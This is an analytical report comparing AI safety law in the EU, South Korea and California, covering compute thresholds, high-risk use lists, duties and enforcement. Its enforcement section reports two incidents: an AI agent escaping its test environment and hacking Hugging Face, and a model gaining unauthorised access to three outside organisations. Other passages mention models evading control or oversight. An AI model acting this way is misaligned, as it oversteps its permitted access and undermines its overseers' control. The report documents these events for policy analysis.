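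Article 7 lets the Commission add or change uses in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, without a new law, and the Act requires it to consider every year whether changes are needed. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an addition within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks, as long as overall protection does not fall.

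The Commission can add a new use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed there. It could add a new way of monitoring employees, but not AI that helps people design pathogens, because none of the eight areas covers that. The Commission may also have to wait until December 2027 to use this power, because Article 7 is in a part of the Act that, read literally, does not apply to Annex III until then.

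Adding new areas to the list requires legislation, which can be slow. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, though the omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

General-purpose models are harder to regulate through a list of uses, even one that can be amended, because legislators cannot anticipate everything that people will do with them. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act now sets separate duties for these models, with a stricter tier for the most powerful.

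The list still covers products that companies build on such models. If the CV company used another firm's language model, the two would have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the CV company needed to comply. The omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The Chinese model law, by comparison, leaves the developer's duty to "cooperate" largely undefined.

The arrangement works less well when nobody has built a recruitment product. An employer might paste 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and this rule might well cover the employer. The employer would then need documentation of training data it had never seen. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the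 chatbot into a high-risk system.

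## The European Union's general-purpose models with systemic risk

Besides classifying products by high-risk use, the AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

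### High-impact capabilities

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with ten times as much compute would not qualify, because it only plays chess. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

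Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The Commission reads the capability test as a standard that rises as the leading models improve, while the compute figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 might therefore argue that the model was far behind the leaders, even if it could help someone write malware just as well as a model that was in the tier in 2025. A moving standard makes sense for keeping officials' attention on the newest models, whose dangers nobody knows yet, but it makes less sense for a danger that stays the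 same however good other models become.

### What counts towards the threshold

The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, even data the developer throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

Take the earlier model with 70 billion parameters, whose training run reached 63 percent of the threshold. Suppose that one trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens were synthetic. The developer had a 405-billion-parameter model write five trillion tokens and kept the best fifth. At two operations per parameter for each token, the writing alone took:

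2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4.05 × 10^24 FLOP

That brings the total to about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. On a literal reading, the developer could get back under it by publishing all five trillion tokens, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. The stated reason for the exclusion is that nobody can tell such data apart from other public text, which hardly applies to a developer that generated the data itself.

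The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25. The tier of a model near the threshold can therefore depend on which reasonable estimate its developer chose.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the tier

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing resources well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. The notice can therefore arrive months before there is a model to test. In it, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. The provider doesn't have to wait for an answer before starting training.

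The provider can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, before training is complete, forecasts of them. A company that had wasted a lot of compute in training might show that its model scored well below the leading ones.

A developer cannot rely on safeguards to keep its model out of the stricter tier. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still classifies the model as having systemic risk. This is the right approach, since safeguards can fail and the stricter tier exists partly to test them.

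Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The stricter duties apply in the meantime, and if the provider succeeds, they stop applying only from the day it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets no deadline for the decision, so a company with a good case might do much of the work these duties require before it gets an answer. Delays would matter more if the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew into the hundreds, as forecasts suggest it could.

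### Designation and the public list

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and access to tools;
- its reach, including the numbers of registered business users and end users.

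Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This does not automatically put the model in the tier, but it gives the European Commission a reason to look at popular models as well as large ones. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for AI agents.

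A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June 2026.

Designation matters more in practice than the wording of Article 51 suggests. Read literally, the article covers a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the most advanced ones, even without designation. But the Commission does not expect a provider below the threshold to notify it or take on the stricter duties unless the Commission has designated the model. A developer that matched the most advanced models with less compute could therefore wait for the Commission to designate its model.

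A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then date back to when the model met the test, and the provider may face a fine.

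Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. More than a year after this duty took effect, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation or successful rebuttal.

A business that wants to build on a model therefore has no official way to look up whether its supplier is subject to the stricter duties. The supplier might reasonably object to a list that revealed a model still in training, but that objection is much weaker once the model is on sale.

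### The two sets of duties

The duties in Article 55 come on top of those that every general-purpose provider has:

| Subject | Every provider (Articles 53 and 54) | Added for systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical file for the authorities; separate information for companies that build on the model | Records of adversarial testing and serious incidents |
| Testing | Describe the testing process and results in the file | Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing |
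| Risk | No general duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level |
| Incidents | No general duty | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| Security | No general duty | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Copyright | Adopt a policy and publish a summary of the training content | Nothing further |
| Providers outside the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU | Nothing further |

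Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The technical file covers the model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies building on the model must receive the information intended for them without having to ask for it. This requirement would help the CV company from the earlier example if it used another firm's model.

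Open-source providers in the lower tier do not have to write either set of documents or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A licence that allowed only research or required large companies to get special permission would not qualify. The exemption does not apply in the upper tier. The 2024 Chinese draft by Zhang and colleagues sets no such limit on its own exemption.

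The stricter duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model is in use. The Commission treats later versions that the same provider develops from that run as the same model, even under new names, so the provider can keep updating one set of documents.

Awkwardly, this approach means that a version released today might still get extra time to comply if it comes from an old enough training run, a possibility the Commission accepts. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

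### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which dangers a provider must look for. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, is more specific. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for those in the upper tier and turns their legal duties into two main documents.

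The first is a company-wide framework that explains how the company will identify and analyse risks, when it will consider them acceptable and who is responsible. The company must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

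For these risks, the company generally defines levels of danger by what a model can do, and specifies the safeguards needed at each level. One level for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Compute brings a company into the tier, and capability thresholds then help determine what it must do there. But the company writes those thresholds itself, much as the CV company chooses its own limit for bias.

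The second document, a report on a particular model, describes the model and how it is meant to behave, the evaluation results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The company normally gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model goes on the market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

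Outside evaluators should normally test the model too. The company can do without them if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal, because the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

The code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 55 doesn't mention a quality management system, but the framework serves much the same purpose by assigning responsibilities and setting procedures in advance.

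The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, as PPC Land reported.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55. It must demonstrate compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it can expect more requests for information. If a company does sign, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code and may take that into account when setting a fine. But a company would gain a legal presumption of compliance only by meeting formal European technical standards, not by signing the code.

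### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

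Suppose a bank takes the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needed about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and trains it further on 100 billion tokens of financial documents. The usual formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 2.43 × 10^23 FLOP

A third of the original compute is about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The bank has used less than 1 percent of the original compute, so the original developer remains the only provider. To exceed a third, the bank would have to train the model on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, which is a third of the original training set.

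If the bank did that, it would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. For a modified model outside the upper tier, the new provider would have to document only its own changes and the data it used.

If the bank does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the bank would reach with 1.4 trillion tokens. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject its customers to a lower limit.

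The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and it describes the rule as mainly for the future. The rule gives most small companies a clear answer, but it is a poor guide to danger, since someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still treat that person as the provider, because the test is whether the risk changes significantly and the one-third figure is only an indication. A company that checked only its compute would not know that this could happen.

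### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, test a model, require safety measures, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a start-up with no revenue can be fined up to €15 million.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reprints the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how a company can respond before it receives a fine.

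The office began with its mildest power, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find providers that have failed to notify it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies.

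Two incidents that summer had made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

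Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has said the office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

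The AI Office may lack the staff for many such investigations. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission still prefers technical discussions with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. As of early December, it did not appear to have announced any fine or recall under these rules.

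The two investigations also raise the legal question of whether the tier covers tests of unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On that reading, a developer would not breach Article 55 if an agent escaped during a test and caused serious damage.

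The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Under the guidelines, the duties start at the main training run, and some internal use counts as putting a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company sells. The Commission's case would be strongest if the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale, or on a new version from the same training run, which the guidelines count as the same model. If the agent ran on an entirely new model that the company had never offered to anyone, the research exemption would be much harder to overcome.

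## South Korea's law: listed sectors and a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act (sometimes translated as the AI Framework Act) took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has one trigger based on how people use AI and another based on training compute. But its duties are much less detailed, its maximum fine is far lower, and its compute threshold is ten times as high. Most of the Act is not regulatory. The official English headings (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) show 17 articles that promote the industry, for instance by supporting start-ups and data centres, and only six that deal with companies' duties.

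The Act calls first-tier AI "high-impact", while second-tier AI is usually called "high-performance". As the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out, a system could fall into both tiers and be subject to both sets of duties.

### The listed sectors

Article 2, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas:

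- energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport;
- health services and medical devices;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests;
- evaluations that greatly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school.

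The system must also have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights. Software that marks a spelling game in a primary school, for example, is in a listed area but would probably not meet this requirement.

The government can add whole new areas by decree, which the European Commission cannot do under the EU's law. According to IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the ministry chose not to use this power when it wrote the decree.

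The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI went further and narrowed the list. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes how. Sangchul Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who helped shape official plans to amend the Act, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but he sets out the articles and guidelines in detail. Some of the differences are large:

| Area in the Act | What the guideline covers |
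|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water | Fully automated supply |
| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Hiring | Fully automated hiring |
| Loans | Certain types of loan review that AI significantly affects |
| Public services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and cost |

A system is usually outside the tier if a person takes part in the decision. Hiring is on the statutory list, but the company that sells software for ranking CVs could probably avoid the duties as long as a recruiter made the final choice. This is a big gap, because a recruiter who receives 500 CVs and reads only the top 20 has left most of the rejections to the software. However, the company can't rely completely on the guideline, because it does not bind the courts.

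The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. This avoids regulating the same product twice, and the lung-scan software would probably benefit. But the ministry has said that few current uses are high-impact apart from highly automated self-driving cars (Level 4 and above), which are among the exempt products. For now, the list of sectors probably subjects very few companies to all the duties.

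### Asking the ministry for a ruling

Article 33 requires a company to check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. If in doubt, the company can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is. The minister must answer, and may set up a specialist committee for advice. The article sets no deadline for the answer and leaves the rest of the procedure to the decree.

A company with a borderline product is much better off with a ruling than a guess, because it would know whether the product was covered before spending money on compliance. Under the EU's exemption for minor tasks, by contrast, a company decides for itself and may find out after launch that the authorities disagree. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports several borderline cases from a talk by Kang Ji-won, a lawyer. It is unclear whether the rules for loan decisions also cover setting insurance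 premiums or trading shares automatically, and whether those for hiring also cover other personnel decisions. If an employee consults an AI's score before deciding, somebody has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

However, the minister rules only on whether the AI is high-impact. Kang's most troubling example is a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI or products that use it, and the bank could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI internally. A ruling that the software was high-impact would not settle whether the Act applies to the bank. If the bank won that argument, applicants might never learn that an AI had assessed them, leaving them little chance to challenge the result.

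Asking for a ruling is also optional, so a company that expects an unwelcome one has a reason not to ask. Article 33 does not require companies that place themselves outside the tier to register or notify anyone, whereas the EU does. The article also does not specify whether a ruling still holds after the company updates its software.

CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, listed the procedure for deciding which systems are high-impact among its "serious concerns" about the draft decree.

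### The duties for high-impact AI

Under Article 34, a company that provides high-impact AI must:

- set up and run a risk management plan;
- plan how to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- set up and run a plan to protect users;
- have people manage and oversee the AI;
- prepare and keep documents that show it has taken these measures.

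The law differs most clearly from the EU's rules in the documents it requires. These must show that the company took the required measures, but Article 34 does not list what they must record about the system's design or test results. It also does not mention a quality management system, or testing as a separate duty. The ministry's guideline on operators' duties fills some of these gaps. It calls for companies to set up an organisation for managing risk, and its section on protecting users includes data collection, system design and testing.

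If the CV company's software were fully automated, the explanation plan would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. The plan would have to describe which features of a CV raised or lowered an applicant's rank, and summarise the past applications in the training data. Under the guideline, the developer prepares this material and whoever sells the product explains it. A company that develops and sells its own product does both, which avoids the problem in the 2023 Chinese draft's definition of a developer.

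Article 35 also requires companies to "endeavor" to assess how their products affect people's fundamental rights, but the ministry cannot punish companies that don't. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. For a company that sells to city councils, this might be a stronger incentive than a small fine.

The assessment must consider groups that have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the decree, planned for July 2026, that would include job seekers and women whose careers have been interrupted, both of which are relevant groups for recruitment software.

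### Whom the duties protect

Park's main criticism is that the Act protects the wrong people. Article 34 requires a plan to protect "users", and under the ministry's guidelines a business that uses AI counts as a user and has no duties of its own.

In Park's example, a developer makes hiring software, a start-up resells it and an employer uses it to assess applicants. The developer and the start-up have the duties, and the employer is the user they must protect. Only the impact assessment directly benefits the applicant, who has the most to lose. The guidelines also recommend considering affected people, but Park thinks this adds to the confusion because the relevant article of the statute doesn't mention them.

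The ministry chose this reading because it understandably wanted to spare every industry that uses AI from a new set of rules. But somebody still has to monitor how the software performs in practice. The guidelines assign much of that work to developers, who may never meet a job applicant and cannot easily intervene in an employer's decisions.

Park is right that employers, hospitals and railway companies can usually protect themselves by contract. He also argues that the Act's phrase for companies that offer products "by use of" AI more naturally refers to businesses that use AI, and a court could agree. The employer would then have some duties, and the start-up might have fewer.

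### The compute threshold and its two conditions

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a figure set by decree. Article 24 of the decree puts it at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions:

- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three tests. Article 32 gives the compute figure as a total, but some English summaries, including those by IAPP and the Stimson Center, describe it as operations per second.

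The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is well above the EU's threshold but reaches only 38 percent of South Korea's. To reach the Korean figure, its developer would have needed this many training tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion

The actual number was 15.6 trillion. Asia Business Daily traces the choice of 10^26 to an American national security memorandum.

The extra conditions make the threshold more selective, since requiring state-of-the-art technology could exclude ordinary models even after they pass 10^26 FLOP. But the conditions can only remove systems from the tier, so Article 32 would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less compute, whereas the European Commission could designate one. The conditions also make the tier less predictable, because a developer has to argue about what counts as "state-of-the-art".

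The Korean rule is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it covers AI systems in general and not only general-purpose models. A system trained only to design proteins could qualify if it met all three tests.

No Korean model had reached the compute threshold when the law took effect. Park cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but he calls such estimates speculative. Asia Business Daily had reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met the standard, although both models were already on the market. Even if the estimates are right, they show only whether a model meets the first of the three tests.

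A developer in this tier must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results of all this work. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the reporting schedule in a draft notice:

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that the system is covered | Within three months |
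| Material change to the system | Within one month |
| Serious incident | Within seven days |
| Afterwards | Every year |

The ministry narrowed the duties for high-impact AI but not these, perhaps because these affect so few companies. Park considers the safety guideline too vague and the compute test out of date. Models increasingly gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a count of training compute does not include.

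### Fines, complaints and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. One test for whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea is annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that amount. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation or suspend the activity, which is a far more serious threat to a large developer than the fine.

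Even this fine is on hold. While drafting the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

Start-ups complained that they did not understand the rules and could not afford to comply. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented at the National Assembly in January 2026, only 2 percent had a compliance plan and were preparing to follow it. Very few of these firms would have been in either of the stricter tiers. But the Act also requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and label what it produces, and those duties apply to many small firms.

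*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly. A bill to delay the Act for three years had already failed to win support in committee.

Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had wanted an EU-style law that banned certain uses of AI, but the Korean Act bans none. The day after it took effect, they said it disregarded citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission had also objected to postponing enforcement.

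The government has accepted part of this criticism. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy told the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects affected people instead of users, and to divide the duties more clearly among developers, sellers and businesses that use AI. It also wants general-purpose models excluded from the high-impact tier. The ministry has set up a task force on the amendments, though Park is unsure how many will reach the final bill.

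Businesses were still asking for clearer criteria six months after the Act took effect, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January 2027. The federation argued that the ministry had not finalised the detailed notice on high-impact duties, according to the Electronic Times' *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026). One developer told the federation that a company might build its systems to the provisional standard and then have to rebuild them.

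That is a good reason to delay fines for breaking the unfinished rules, but a weaker reason to delay fines for not telling users that a product contains AI, because a company can tell them in its terms of use or on the packaging.

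## California, New York and federal bills: compute and revenue thresholds

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first AI safety law in the United States. It used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure South Korea later adopted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill that adds a revenue test. New York has copied most of SB 53's definitions, and Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models. Congress has not settled whether federal law should replace these state laws.

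### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, set two tests for a "covered model". Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and the computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The cost test would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes this many chip-hours:

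10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the model is covered. At $1 per chip-hour, the same training costs about $69 million, and a model is not covered until its training uses 1.44 × 10^26 operations. A cost threshold makes sense for sparing developers without much money, but it makes less sense for catching dangerous models, because cheaper chips don't make a model safer.

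A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have taken on the developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed both compute figures by regulation, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would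 have checked its compliance every year, with access to unredacted documents.

In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the governor objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its risk. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

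Both of Newsom's complaints are fair, since compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but they call for different remedies. A capability test would help with small, dangerous models, and a list of uses like the EU's would help with harmless uses of large ones. SB 53 adopted neither as its trigger, but kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenue. Newsom's complaint about small models therefore applies even more strongly to the law he signed. His complaint about harmless uses matters less under SB 53 because the duties are much lighter.

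### SB 53's two tiers

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

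A company knows its compute tier early, because the definition covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. The revenue test lags behind a company's growth. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028. A start-up that raised billions from investors and trained the most powerful model in the world would stay in the lower tier if it sold nothing. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a large group from avoiding the upper tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue.

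The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the California law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

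The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example had already reached 38 percent of the threshold, so Brookings can't be right that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. Its statement that no current model meets the threshold can't be right either, because the law would cover no companies if nobody had trained or started training a model above it.

The two tiers have the following duties:

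| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, by the release of a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
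| Critical safety incident | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the office a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
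| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees, and no contracts that silence them | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to whoever used it |
| Maximum civil penalty | None in SB 53's penalty clause | $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause in the last row names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under that clause. A wronged whistleblower could still sue the smaller developer.

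The $1 million penalty is low even for a large developer. It is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent. Only the attorney general can bring a case, but a public lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

### What the framework has to contain

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

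The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify such risks, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside evaluation and internal governance. As in the EU, the company chooses the thresholds itself.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, says that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, so a company could comply by publishing that it uses no outside evaluators. The bill also has no separate duty to keep technical documentation, and the closest it comes to requiring a quality management system is the part of the framework on internal governance.

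The law clearly covers models that a company keeps for its own use, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. The company's framework must address risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight, and an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. But a model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, and the public might learn nothing about it because the summaries the company sends to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

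### Changes before SB 53 passed

An earlier version was much stricter. To answer opponents, according to the committee, the bill's drafters:

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
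- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted which employees the law's whistleblower rules protect. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and learns that the company skipped a test would probably not qualify.

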